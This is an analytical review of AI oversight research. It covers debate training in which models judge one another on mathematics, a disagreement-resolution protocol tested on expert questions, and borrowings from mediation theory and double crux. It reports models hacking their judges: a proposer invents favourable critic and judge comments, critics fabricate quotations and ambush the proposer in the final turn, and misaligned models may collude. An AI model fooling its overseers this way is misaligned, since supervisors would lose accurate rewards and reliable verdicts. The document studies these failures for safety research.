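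In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9, in order, to the top of a secretary's pile during the day. The secretary always types the top letter and has finished letter 8 by lunch. The task is to count the orders in which the remaining letters could be typed after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always arrive next and be typed first, which gives 128 orders. The correct count is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. The proposer added invented comments from a critic who found no flaws and a judge who praised the logic, and the real judge approved the incorrect solution.

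### What the critic changed

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy did not collapse. The table shows the highest accuracy each kind of training reached on problems the model had not trained on.

| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward rose |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy held roughly steady |
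| Checker compares the final answer with the true one | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Training with true answers beat training without a critic by 4.7 points. Debate gained 2.1 of those points, or about 45% of the gap, which is the headline result.

That percentage is less certain than the two-point gain it is based on, because the gap is small and the 77.3% comes from a single training run. If the true peak were 75.9%, the lower end of its confidence interval, the same gain would be about 66% of the gap. The team also estimates a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

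The lasting accuracy matters more than the peak, because a developer without the true answers would not know when to stop training. A method that peaks at 72.6% and then gets worse will probably end up with an accuracy below 72.6%.

Some of this stability may come from slower training. To keep the two-player game stable, the team made each update a quarter of the usual size, and only half of each batch trained the proposer to write solutions. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so they don't isolate the effect of smaller updates. The proposer reached a higher accuracy with a critic than without one, so it had not simply learned less. Still, a run without a critic at the slower rate would be a fairer comparison.

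The critic's better arguments were specific. In one debate, the proposer found the minimum of an expression by assuming that a sum could be as low as about 3.62. The critic replied that at this value the relevant equation has only one real root, but the problem requires three. The judge worked through the objection and rejected the solution. In another debate, the critic invented an objection to a correct solution, and the judge rejected the objection after checking the algebra.

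Other ways to help the judge did not work. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the proposer learned to hack the judge faster than before. Making the proposer write short numbered steps also lowered accuracy, even though shorter steps should be easier to check.

### A weaker judge and a second reply

The researchers then made the judge much weaker by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the proposer hacked this judge very quickly. A critic slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and a critic followed by a rebuttal slowed it further. With both, the proposer became almost as accurate as it had with the stronger judge and a critic alone. In preliminary tests, a rebuttal had not helped the stronger judge, apparently because one critique was enough to keep its verdicts reliable.

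This is some of the better evidence that later turns can be useful. Experiments with prompted models had found that one critique provided nearly all of the benefit. In theory, debaters carefully narrow their dispute, but here the critic often made up quotations from the solution or falsely said that the proposer had misread the problem. The proposer replied in capital letters and accused the critic of misconduct. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it could read the rebuttal, perhaps because the rebuttal made the critic's false claims less convincing.

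### When the reward and the instructions conflict

In another test, the prompt told the proposer to solve each problem privately and then hide a subtle error that led to a wrong answer. At first the proposer complied, and accuracy was very low. It was sometimes clumsy, and one solution included the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training continued, the proposer began to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as under the ordinary prompt, with or without a critic. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a false answer.

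They call this a relatively mild test, because a prompt is easier to override than a goal the model acquired in earlier training. A model with such a goal might also cooperate with its own copy. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, and that two misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. They plan to start debate training before a model is misaligned enough to collude.

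The reward overrode instructions to be honest just as easily. One version of the critic's prompt told it to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions, while another told it to make the strongest case against every solution. The critic often conceded early in training, but late in training it rarely did and behaved the same under both prompts, because it earned no reward for a concession that the judge believed.

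### The critic can hack the judge too

The favourable results depend on limiting the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed during training, and they think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

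If the critic always wins, the judge rejects every solution, and the proposer has nothing to learn from because correct and wrong answers both score zero. A judge that approves everything is just as unhelpful. The critic has a structural advantage because it can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer has to prepare for any attack. Even when limited to 150 words, the critic used bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, although the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

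An error in a long proof may take more than the allowed 150 words to explain, and a judge who never hears the explanation may approve the proof. Irving and colleagues' original design also relied on short statements, but it let a debater explain a difficult point over several turns, while here the critic speaks only once. Longer debates made up of short turns might preserve more of the critic's reasoning, although the capital letters in the rebuttal experiment suggest that each extra turn would also give the players another chance to hack the judge.

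Tolerating a critic that lies raises another problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton want accurate rewards mainly because rewarding a model for bad behaviour may make it more generally misaligned. Their example is a coding agent that learns to tamper with its tests and then comes to act as if the ends justify the means. But in their experiment the proposer and the critic share a network, so the model that a developer keeps has also been rewarded for bluffing. They have not yet tested whether debate training affects deception outside the debates.

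Another team trained a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B, on easier competition problems the same year, with less reassuring results. With a weak judge, the proposer's accuracy rose more than it did without a critic, but the judge became less accurate because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In the version with four turns, it first said the solution appeared correct, then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

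The proposer improved even though the judge got worse. This is possible because reward can still favour correct answers when the judge rejects most solutions. If the judge approves 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a correct solution still receives four times as much reward on average, and training can use that difference. The danger is that the difference may disappear as the critic improves.

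Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute the contrast to the choice of model and problems. The other team's model could already solve most of its problems and judge solutions to them well. They think the team therefore handicapped it by cutting its reasoning to 768 tokens, whereas their own model still had a lot to learn about mathematics and criticism. This is plausible, since a critic with little left to learn about finding errors can increase its reward mainly by becoming more persuasive. But it can't be the whole explanation, because their own critic also took over when they let it write freely, on hard problems and with a more capable model. The other team's critic could write several hundred words per turn. The difference in length may explain as much as the difference in difficulty, and running the easier problems with a 100-word limit would help separate the two effects.

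### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, wanted a cheaper way to study the same pressures without training. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The weaker judge, a Qwen model, then read each exchange and estimated the probability that the solution was correct. With these estimates, the team could apply best-of-N selection separately to the solutions, critiques and rebuttals.

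If N answers are ranked from the lowest score to the highest, and the proposer submits the best of n random draws, the probability that it submits the answer with rank k is

P(k) = (k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

If the proposer draws once from 50 answers, it submits the judge's favourite 2% of the time. This rises to 18% with ten draws and 33% with twenty, so increasing the number of draws, n, simulates stronger pressure to please the judge. Writing the full set of exchanges cost about $500 per question.

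The main study covered 28 questions, including programming problems, grid puzzles and proofs in the formal language Lean. On the programming problems, selecting solutions more strongly for the judge's approval alone made them less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this effect. A rebuttal further improved accuracy on programming and puzzles but reduced it on the Lean proofs, where giving the proposer more room to think helped more than debate did.

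However, selecting the strongest critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy beyond adding an ordinary critic. The study had too few questions to detect a small effect. The ordinary critic was also stronger than it sounds, because each solution's score was an average over all 50 critiques. A follow-up analysis posted below the study found that extra critiques helped mostly because of this averaging, and little because of picking the most damaging ones.

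On five of the ten programming problems, selecting the most convincing critiques helped because they more often identified an input on which the program failed. On another problem, no critique found such an input, and selection reduced accuracy. Pushing the critic to be more convincing seems to help reveal the truth only when the critic is able to find a decisive objection, and otherwise to make its critiques more persuasive without making them more informative.

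Even the successful critiques were not always sound. One program was supposed to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a network. The winning critique used a network with a centre and two end points, starting from the centre. The program gives 6 for this case, and the critique said the right answer was 4. The right answer is 5, so the critic had found a real failure but described it wrongly, and the judge was still completely convinced.

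Brown-Cohen and Kenton reached a different conclusion about training the critic. In their preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn was no better than having none, and they consider training both players essential. The two results may be compatible, because best-of-N selection works on one question at a time, while training can discover a trick that works on every question. When the DeepMind team trained on only a fifth of its problems, the proposer's ability to please the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. A judge's weaknesses are probably much the same from one problem to the next, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. Long training would also have time to find the weaknesses of a fixed critic, while twenty draws on a single question may not be enough.

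### From mathematics to tasks without checkable answers

The researchers could see the hacking because they could check the answers to mathematics problems. A developer training a model to write research plans could not measure accuracy this way, and would not know how to set the word limit either. The DeepMind team says balancing the game took care and iteration, and it could recognise a bad setting because it could compare the judge's verdicts with the true answers.

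The judge was also not much weaker than the model it supervised. It could solve 66.7% of the new problems by itself, while the best debate-trained proposer solved 74.7%. Both came from the same family of models and probably share much of their training data. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that supervising a far more capable system could fail in different ways. They think their setup is closer to what developers will do, which is to use one generation of models to judge the training of the next. People would write the rules of the debate and audit the results, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, more than anyone could read.

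Using mathematics may have made debate look worse in one respect. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a flawed step can still end in the right number, so the judge might have to solve the problem itself even after the critic had exposed a flaw. On a task where the reasoning is what matters, finding the flaw could be enough. But the judge would then need to recognise a serious flaw without a final answer to check it against, and a critic that has learned to call every flaw catastrophic would make that harder.

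Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest studying such tasks by training small models with a small judge and measuring accuracy against the judgments of a more powerful model, kept out of training, in place of the true answers. This would detect tricks that fool only the weaker judge. But if both judges share a weakness, such as a preference for long and confident critiques, the measured accuracy would rise along with the reward and the experiment would look like a success.

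## How does disagreement resolution replace the contest with mediation?

In the training experiments, the players bluffed because each earned its reward at the other's expense. Disagreement resolution removes this contest by having the models look for the right answer instead of defending opposing ones. Jiang and colleagues tell two models that disagree to work out which answer is right, and either model may change its answer. The judge may then receive one answer that both models accept, whereas a debate always requires the judge to choose between two opposing cases. The approach borrows from mediation and the conversational technique of double crux.

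### Conflict without competition

A court decides a dispute for the people in it, whereas a mediator has no power to impose an outcome and helps them reach one they can both accept. Much of the theory behind mediation comes from the social psychologist Morton Deutsch. His lecture *Conflicts: Productive and Destructive* (1969) distinguishes conflict from competition. People are in conflict whenever their actions get in each other's way, but they are in competition only if their goals are opposed, so that one person's success makes the other's less likely. Deutsch and his wife were in conflict over which lotion to put on their son's mosquito bites, but they weren't in competition, because both wanted the bites to heal.

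Two models that give different answers to a chemistry question are in much the same position until someone rewards them for winning. Deutsch writes that people who compete tend to mislead or intimidate each other, believe little of what they hear, and come to think that one side must impose the solution. People who treat the conflict as a shared problem exchange information more openly, and each can use what the other knows.

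Deutsch's *The Resolution of Conflict* (1973) sets aside "pure" conflict, in which one side inevitably loses what the other gains, and studies conflicts where both sides could gain. A zero-sum debate is pure conflict by design, so a mediator could do little for the debaters unless their goals changed first. Jiang and colleagues change those goals by changing the instructions.

Deutsch thinks a cooperative settlement is more likely when respected third parties encourage it and help the disputants solve the problem. He also adopts Roger Fisher's advice to make conflicts smaller, for example by arguing about whether someone was unfair on one occasion rather than whether they are unfair in general.

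Other parts of his account fit AI oversight less well. Deutsch counts a conflict as productive if everyone involved is satisfied with the outcome, but a supervisor needs the right answer, and two models can be satisfied with a wrong one. He also warns of "premature agreement", when people converge before airing their real differences. He thinks a contest with rules can help prevent this, because people who know that a dispute will stay within limits can safely pursue it further. By that reasoning, a well-regulated debate has an advantage over a friendly discussion.

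### Looking for a claim that would change both minds

The Center for Applied Rationality, or CFAR, which runs workshops on reasoning, published its account of double crux in 2016 and cross-posted it to LessWrong. Suppose two people disagree about a claim A, such as "middle school students should wear uniforms". They look for another claim, B, that meets three conditions:

- They disagree about B too.
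- The person who believes A would give it up if B turned out to be false.
- The person who rejects A would accept it if B turned out to be true.

For school uniforms, B might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. Once the two people find B, they agree on what evidence would settle their argument. Taken literally, the conditions mean that these two people would accept or reject A and B together, so B is useful only if it is easier to check than A. CFAR therefore recommends choosing a B that is more concrete than A and, if it is still too vague, repeating the search until they reach something they can look up or test.

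Debate and double crux both narrow a dispute until someone can check it. In debate, the opponent chooses which sub-claim to attack, whereas in double crux people volunteer the weak points in their own positions. CFAR argues that you know better than anyone else what your beliefs rest on, but that in an ordinary argument you have an incentive to hide it so that the other person attacks something else.

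CFAR's instructions begin with defining terms and picking a specific case. Each person then lists their own cruxes separately, to avoid anchoring on the other's ideas, before they compare lists. They test a candidate crux by imagining it true and then false, to see whether it would change their minds. The process requires good faith and a willingness to be wrong. Some disputes have no single crux, and CFAR gives the example of a belief that rests on eight considerations, any five of which would be enough. CFAR admits that its method for finding cruxes is the weakest part of the technique, and its supporting evidence is workshop experience, not controlled tests.

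### The protocol step by step

Jiang and colleagues define a crux as the disputed premise, inference step or sub-question behind the mismatch between two arguments. Their protocol runs as follows:

1. Two models, the consultants, answer the same multiple-choice question separately, each with four or five steps of reasoning. The protocol continues only if their answers differ.
2. Each consultant reads the other's latest answer and reasoning, and rereads its own.
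3. It lists every concrete conflict between them, such as a different number or an unstated assumption. For each conflict, it writes whether it has the stronger argument, the other consultant does, or neither does.
4. It keeps its answer or adopts the other's, writes out its reasoning again, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
5. If the answers now match, the exchange stops. Otherwise the consultants repeat steps 2 to 4, for up to five turns in total.
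6. The judge gives the final answer.

The judge's instructions are to look for coherent and consistent reasoning instead of relying on its own knowledge of the subject. The judge may also reject an answer that both consultants accept. In the formal definition, the judge reads the whole transcript, but the published prompt includes only each consultant's latest answer and reasoning, the number of turns they used and whether they agree. A judge who relied on that summary could not tell which argument had led a consultant to change its answer, or whether the argument was good.

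### Two exchanges

One sample question in the paper concerns a genetic disease that wastes muscle. Cells copy a gene into RNA, cut out some stretches and join the remaining pieces, called exons. In this disease some exons are missing, which shifts the rest of the message so the cell misreads it. The proposed drug is a short synthetic strand that sticks to the RNA and makes the cell skip one more exon, so the message lines up again. The question is which structure the therapy does not involve: a lariat, R-loops, a polyA tail or antisense.

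An exchange might go like this. Consultant 1 answers "polyA tail", because the tail is at the end of the RNA and the drug acts in the middle. Consultant 2 answers "R-loops", because an R-loop contains RNA paired with DNA, while the drug binds only to RNA. When they compare their reasoning, they find two conflicts:

- **Whether the drug creates an R-loop.** Consultant 1 had assumed that any strand paired with genetic material would count. It accepts the definition and records that the other consultant has the stronger argument.
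- **Whether the tail is involved.** Consultant 2 replies that the shortened message needs its tail to survive and to produce protein. If only structures that the drug touches counted, the lariat, a loop of RNA that the cell discards after cutting, would be uninvolved as well, and the question would have more than one right answer.

The crux is whether "involved" means touched by the drug or needed for the treatment to work. Consultant 1 accepts the wider meaning and changes its answer to "R-loops", while Consultant 2 keeps its answer. The exchange stops after one turn. A judge who knows little biology could follow the point about the lariat. In Jiang and colleagues' published sample prompt, both consultants gave "R-loops" after four turns.

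A complete exchange in the paper about an arithmetic puzzle went less smoothly. The consultants had to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and choose the correct intermediate result from a list. The solution is (3 + 3/7) × 7, so the right choice is 3/7.

| Turn | GPT-4o's answer (confidence) | Claude Sonnet 4's answer (confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 3/7 |
| 1 | 3/7 (high) | 6 (medium) |
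| 2 | 6 (high) | 3/7 (high) |
| 3 | 3/7 (high) | 3/7 (high) |

Because both consultants update at the same time, each adopted the other's answer in the first turn, and they swapped back in the second. In the third, Claude kept 3/7 and identified the crux, which was that GPT-4o's calculation, 3 × 7 + 3, leaves out one of the sevens. GPT-4o switched to 3/7 in that same turn, before it could read the objection. It had seen only Claude's working solution from the turn before.

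The exchange also nearly ended with the wrong answer. If GPT-4o had kept its answer of 6 in the first turn, both consultants would have answered 6 and the protocol would have stopped. GPT-4o rated its confidence as high in every turn, although it changed its answer each time.

### A fixed procedure in place of a mediator

No third party takes part in these discussions. Jiang and colleagues call the judge a "passive mediator", but the judge acts as an adjudicator, making a binding decision only after the discussion has ended. The closest thing to a mediator is the prompt the consultants receive at every turn. It instructs them to read each other's reasoning and name their conflicts, but it cannot detect when they are using a word in different senses or have just swapped answers.

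A person could act as the mediator. CFAR describes a three-person version of double crux in which the least active person tries to work out how the other two are misunderstanding each other and offers a translation. Jiang and colleagues leave an active judge to future work.

The search for a crux is also looser than CFAR's. The consultants are prompted to list every conflict, but not to consider whether settling a particular one would change either consultant's answer. A consultant may therefore win an argument about a side issue and count it as a reason to keep its answer. In the formal definition, both consultants derive a crux from the same pair of arguments by the same rule, so they should arrive at the same one. In practice, each consultant writes its own list, and in the puzzle the lists often differed.

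The formal protocol also lets a consultant choose only between its own previous answer and the other's. If one says A and the other says B when the answer is C, they can't reach C however long they discuss it. The paper's analysis avoids this case by assuming that one of the two initial answers is correct, though the actual prompt accepted any of the listed options. Limiting the choice to the two initial answers would severely handicap human mediators. Deutsch compares productive conflict with creative thinking, in which people restate a problem and find a solution that nobody had proposed at the start.

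### The three ways an exchange can end

When one consultant is right and the other wrong, each can keep its answer or adopt the other's, so there are four possible results in each turn.

| | Wrong consultant keeps its answer | Wrong consultant adopts the right one |
|---|---|---|
| **Right consultant keeps its answer** | They still disagree | They agree on the truth |
| **Right consultant adopts the wrong one** | They agree on an error | They swap answers and still disagree |

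An exchange is an agreement trap if the consultants end up agreeing on a wrong answer. If they still disagree after the last turn, the judge has to choose between their answers, as in a debate. In the form of debate that Jiang and colleagues analyse, every exchange ends this way because neither debater may concede, though a debater could give up in Irving and colleagues' original game.

Suppose the judge always accepts an answer that both consultants support. The judge's accuracy is then

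accuracy ≈ P(true agreement) + q × P(continuing disagreement)

where q is the judge's chance of choosing correctly between two answers. Agreement traps add nothing. The full formula also allows for a judge who occasionally rejects an agreed answer, or who picks an answer that neither consultant gave.

Suppose in each turn the consultant with the right answer keeps it 80% of the time, and the one with the wrong answer gives it up 40% of the time. The chance of reaching the truth in one turn is 0.8 × 0.4, or 32%. The chance of falling into a trap is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%, and the remaining 56% of exchanges continue. If these rates stay the same for five turns, 68.7% of exchanges end in the truth, 25.8% in a trap and 5.5% in disagreement. The table compares the judge's accuracy in disagreement resolution and in debate, assuming q is the same in both.

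| q | Debate | Resolution, one turn | Resolution, five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60.0% | 71.5% |
| 60% | 60% | 65.6% | 72.0% |
| 80% | 80% | 76.8% | 73.1% |

More discussion helps the two weaker judges and harms the strongest one. In this example about 73% of agreements are correct, however many turns the consultants take. A judge who would choose correctly less often than that gains when the consultants settle the matter themselves, and a judge who would choose correctly more often loses. The same rule holds in general. If q is equal in both protocols, disagreement resolution beats debate exactly when

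P(true agreement) / (P(true agreement) + P(agreement trap)) > q

In practice, q may differ between debate and disagreement resolution. A transcript of two models trying to win reads differently from one of two models working together, and the disputes that remain after five turns of discussion are probably the hardest to judge.

### What the theorems establish

Jiang and colleagues prove three theorems about this model. The first is that consultants can be guaranteed to help a judge only if at least one of them is more capable than the judge. In the proof, two consultants know nothing, so when they disagree and one of them is right, each is equally likely to be the one who is right. Under one permitted protocol, both adopt the first consultant's answer. A judge who trusts their agreement is then right about half the time, which harms any judge who would have done better alone. The theorem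 does not show that more capable consultants will help.

The second theorem is that the judge's ability matters little if the consultants nearly always agree. In the example above, raising q from 50% to 80% adds 30 points to accuracy in a debate but less than two points after five turns of disagreement resolution. Jiang and colleagues present this as an advantage for weak judges, and it is one when the agreements are good. But it also means a supervisor who understands the question well has little influence on the result.

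This insensitivity arises partly because the proof assumes that strong and weak judges are equally likely to accept an agreed answer, so their behaviour after an agreement cancels out of the comparison. A strong judge might well reject more of the wrong agreements. If a judge in the example caught half of the agreement traps and knew the right answer each time, accuracy would rise by almost 13 points. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, however, judges almost never did this.

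The main claim, the third theorem, is that disagreement resolution gives a sufficiently weak judge higher accuracy than debate, provided the consultants are reasonably calibrated. The theorem depends on a lemma about calibration that contains a mistake.

### Testing the calibration argument

In the lemma, each consultant has a score β, the average of (Z − p)². Z is 1 if the consultant chooses the correct answer and 0 if not, and p is its confidence in the correct answer. This is the Brier score again, so lower is better. According to the lemma, a consultant that acts on its beliefs has at most a 4β chance of choosing wrongly.

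A consultant can be certain of the wrong answer and choose it. Its confidence in the correct answer is then p = 0, and Z = 0 because it chooses wrongly. Its score is (0 − 0)² = 0, which is perfect. The lemma implies that its chance of being wrong should be zero, but it is wrong every time.

The proof fails because it treats an error as a choice that conflicts with the consultant's belief, such as choosing the wrong answer while thinking the right one more likely. A consultant that always acts on its beliefs never makes this kind of error, even if those beliefs are wrong. The score therefore measures whether the consultant follows its own opinion and how firmly it holds that opinion, so it doesn't protect against confident mistakes.

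The lemma does hold if p means the consultant's confidence in whichever answer it has chosen, and that confidence is at least one half. Each wrong answer then scores at least (0 − ½)², or ¼. Since β is the average score, the chance of a wrong answer can't exceed 4β. For example, if a consultant is wrong 20% of the time, β must be at least 0.05. The consultant that was certain of its mistake now gets the worst possible score, 1.

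Even this corrected version gives only a weak guarantee. If each of two consultants is wrong at most 4β of the time, then one or both are wrong at most 8β of the time, so both are right at least 1 − 8β of the time. A judge who guesses between two debaters is right half the time, so the guarantee is better than guessing only if β is below 1/16.

In the experiments, β cannot be that low. Jiang and colleagues convert a confidence of low, medium or high into 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, so the best possible score is 1/16, whether the answer is right, (1 − 0.75)², or wrong, (0 − 0.25)². Since β is an average of these scores, it cannot fall below 1/16, and the guarantee cannot exceed 50%. Low confidence also breaks the corrected lemma, because 0.25 is less than one half. The lowest β they report, for one model on moves from the wrong answer to the right one, is 0.068, which would give a guarantee of about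 46%.

A finer confidence scale would remove this limit but leave a very demanding condition. A consultant that always states a confidence of c and is right exactly that often is perfectly calibrated, and its β is c(1 − c), which is below 1/16 only when c is above about 93%. A consultant that is right 70% of the time and says so is also perfectly calibrated, but its β is 0.21, so the guarantee is useless. The theorem therefore requires both consultants to end up right nearly all the time, and in that case we would already expect their agreements to be right.

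Comparing agreements with q does not require the lemma. If the judge can only guess, disagreement resolution beats debate whenever the consultants agree on the truth more often than they agree on an error. Whether they do can't be established from their stated confidence alone, so it has to be measured on questions with known answers.

The formal model also leaves out the problem that motivated the protocol, which is that judges can fall for persuasive falsehoods. It assumes that a judge with no ability chooses between two answers at random and that greater ability never makes the choice worse, so q is never below 50%. If persuasive falsehoods pushed q below 50%, the case for disagreement resolution over debate would be stronger.

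### When one consultant does not cooperate

Jiang and colleagues argue that disagreement resolution is structurally safer than debate because following the truth is the most efficient way to resolve a disagreement. But a disagreement ends soonest when either side gives in, regardless of which side is right. Jiang and colleagues assume that consultants generally follow their instructions and reason reliably, and they consider both protocols "similarly vulnerable" to a fundamentally dishonest model.

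That seems to overrate disagreement resolution. Debate gives the honest side a reason to expose a liar, and in their version the honest side cannot concede. In disagreement resolution, an honest consultant gets no reward for holding out and is told to take the other's argument seriously. Suppose a dishonest consultant never gives up its false answer, while the honest one has an 80% chance of keeping the true answer in each turn. After five turns, the honest consultant is still objecting in only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of exchanges, and the other 67% have ended in an agreement trap. If q is 60%, the judge is right about 20% of the time, compared with 60% in a debate. Even if the honest consultant has a 95% chance of holding firm in each turn, the judge is right only 46% of the time.

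According to Deutsch, people who are trying to cooperate usually start to compete when the other side does. This is bad for a marriage, but it would give a consultant some protection against a liar. However, the disagreement resolution prompt does not tell a consultant to become more guarded if the other consultant seems to be acting in bad faith.

Jiang and colleagues have tried the protocol only on models that follow prompts, and have not used it for training. To train models with it, a developer would have to decide what to reward. Rewarding agreement would encourage a consultant to give in quickly or to press the other consultant until it gave in. Rewarding the judge's approval would have much the same effect, since the judge accepts nearly every agreement.

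## Does disagreement resolution lead weak judges to the truth?

Jiang and colleagues tested disagreement resolution on 620 expert-level questions. Weak judges answered 62.1% correctly after disagreement resolution, compared with 49.2% after a debate. The gain came almost entirely from what the consultants settled between themselves, because the judges accepted nearly everything they agreed on.

### How the experiment worked

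The questions came from three multiple-choice collections. GPQA covers graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. SuperGPQA covers 285 graduate disciplines, including law and medicine, and Humanity's Last Exam covers more than 100 subjects at the limit of what experts know. Jiang and colleagues had two models answer each question separately and kept only those that exactly one model got right.

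The experiments used two pairs of consultants. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 367 usable disagreements, and two open models, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, produced 253. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, both much weaker than the consultants.

Each judge answered alone and then with help under three protocols: a five-round debate with at most 150 words per argument, double consultancy with five rounds of arguments from each consultant, and disagreement resolution of up to five turns. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of the stronger consultant's first answer, without a judge or discussion.

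| Consultants | Unaided judge | Debate | Double consultancy | Disagreement resolution | Stronger consultant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 52.2% | 59.3% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 46.3% | 54.6% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Average | 19.6% | 49.2% | 57.0% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

The gain over debate averaged 12.9 points, but it was 4.3 points for GPT-4o and Claude and 21.3 points for GLM and Kimi.

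Newer models have overtaken all four consultants. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of the 198 hardest GPQA questions, from its overall index in September because leading models had saturated it. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on the firm's *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Jiang and colleagues put frontier models at roughly 20% to 40% on Humanity's Last Exam, but Claude Fable 5 now scores 55.5% on the text-only questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*. If two models each score 96% on GPQA Diamond, one can be right and the other wrong on at most about 15 questions, so repeating the experiment with current models would require harder material.

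### The case for the protocol

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of consultants, benchmark and judge. In eight of those 10, the 95% confidence interval for the gain excluded zero. Neither of the two losses was statistically significant.

| Consultants | Benchmark | Judge | Debate | Double consultancy | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude | GPQA | GPT-4o-mini | 63.9% | 60.9% | 67.5% |
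| GPT-4o, Claude | GPQA | Gemma | 50.0% | 52.2% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o, Claude | SuperGPQA | GPT-4o-mini | 68.3% | 66.7% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o, Claude | SuperGPQA | Gemma | 52.0% | 61.4% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o, Claude | Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-4o-mini | 34.7% | 58.0% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4o, Claude | Humanity's Last Exam | Gemma | 44.3% | 56.8% | 37.5% |
| GLM, Kimi | GPQA | GPT-4o-mini | 69.2% | 66.7% | 77.2% |
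| GLM, Kimi | GPQA | Gemma | 46.8% | 45.2% | 74.3% |
| GLM, Kimi | SuperGPQA | GPT-4o-mini | 41.7% | 52.8% | 66.2% |
| GLM, Kimi | SuperGPQA | Gemma | 46.2% | 56.9% | 66.7% |
| GLM, Kimi | Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-4o-mini | 32.6% | 51.2% | 58.8% |
| GLM, Kimi | Humanity's Last Exam | Gemma | 41.3% | 55.0% | 62.5% |

The disagreements also arose naturally because each consultant started from its own answer instead of an assigned one, as two models would if a supervisor consulted both.

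Jiang and colleagues also argue that the protocol helps most when the judge is weak, which is when supervisors most need it. With disagreement resolution, Gemma averaged 61.9% and GPT-4o-mini 62.2% over the six sets of questions, compared with 46.8% and 51.7% with debate. Even a very weak judge could therefore get the full benefit of a good pair of consultants.

The same similarity means that "10 of 12" overstates the evidence. Each set of questions appears twice, once per judge, and the choice of judge made little difference under disagreement resolution. The twelve comparisons are effectively six, and the three with GLM and Kimi accounted for most of the gain.

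### Debate did no better than a coin toss

An unaided judge had to choose among all the options, and on GPQA, which has four options per question, both judges did about as well as guessing. In the other conditions, the judge heard arguments for two answers, one of which was always right, so picking between them at random would have scored about 50%. The rise from 19.6% unaided to 49.2% after debate therefore doesn't show that judges learned anything from the arguments, since narrowing the choice to two answers could explain all of it.

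Jiang and colleagues did not test judges who saw the two answers without any reasoning, which would have shown how much each protocol adds beyond narrowing the choice to two. If those judges would have scored 50%, as seems likely, debate added nothing on average, double consultancy added 7 percentage points and disagreement resolution added 12. Elasky and colleagues tested a similar condition, in which judges saw a proposed solution with no debate.

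Debate's average result combines debates that helped the judge with debates that hurt it. As judge, GPT-4o-mini was right 63.9% and 69.2% of the time after debates on GPQA, so those debates helped. On Humanity's Last Exam it was right only about a third of the time, well below the 50% expected from a coin toss. Either the wrong side argued more convincingly, or the judge sometimes named an answer that neither debater had defended. The published figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

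Gemma's accuracy was never much above 50% after a debate. Gemma may simply be bad at judging debates, since its accuracy also fell sharply after debates in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Half of the comparison with debate therefore depends on a judge that may be unsuited to debate.

### Following the stronger model

A supervisor who always took Claude's first answer when it was paired with GPT-4o, and Kimi's when it was paired with GLM, would have been right on 64.6% of these questions. That is 2.5 points better than disagreement resolution, without any discussion or judge. Disagreement resolution did almost 8 points worse than following Claude in the first pair, but 2.7 points better than following Kimi in the second.

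The comparison is a little unfair to the protocol, because a supervisor may not know which model is stronger. On familiar subjects, the supervisor could probably find out by testing the models on a few dozen questions with known answers. For a new kind of problem, there might be no such questions, and a method that works without knowing which model is stronger would be valuable.

Jiang and colleagues tested this by discarding questions at random until each consultant was right about half the time, so a judge who always followed either model would score about 50%. Averaged across their published results, disagreement resolution scored 58.8% on the balanced questions and debate scored 42.4%. Disagreement resolution scored higher in 11 of the 12 conditions.

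The paper's best evidence comes from GPQA and SuperGPQA, where disagreement resolution averaged 66.8% on the balanced questions. Deferring to the stronger model cannot explain that figure, so the consultants' discussions must have helped separate right answers from wrong ones to some degree. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average was only 42.8%, which is worse than always choosing the same model's answer.

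Debate lost about seven points when the questions were balanced, while disagreement resolution lost about three. This suggests that some of debate's original score came from judges siding with the stronger model, whose answer was usually right.

### Advisers who never speak to each other

Disagreement resolution beat double consultancy in 9 of the 12 conditions, but debate did so in only 4. Jiang and colleagues write that the interactive protocols generally beat double consultancy, which is true of disagreement resolution but not of debate.

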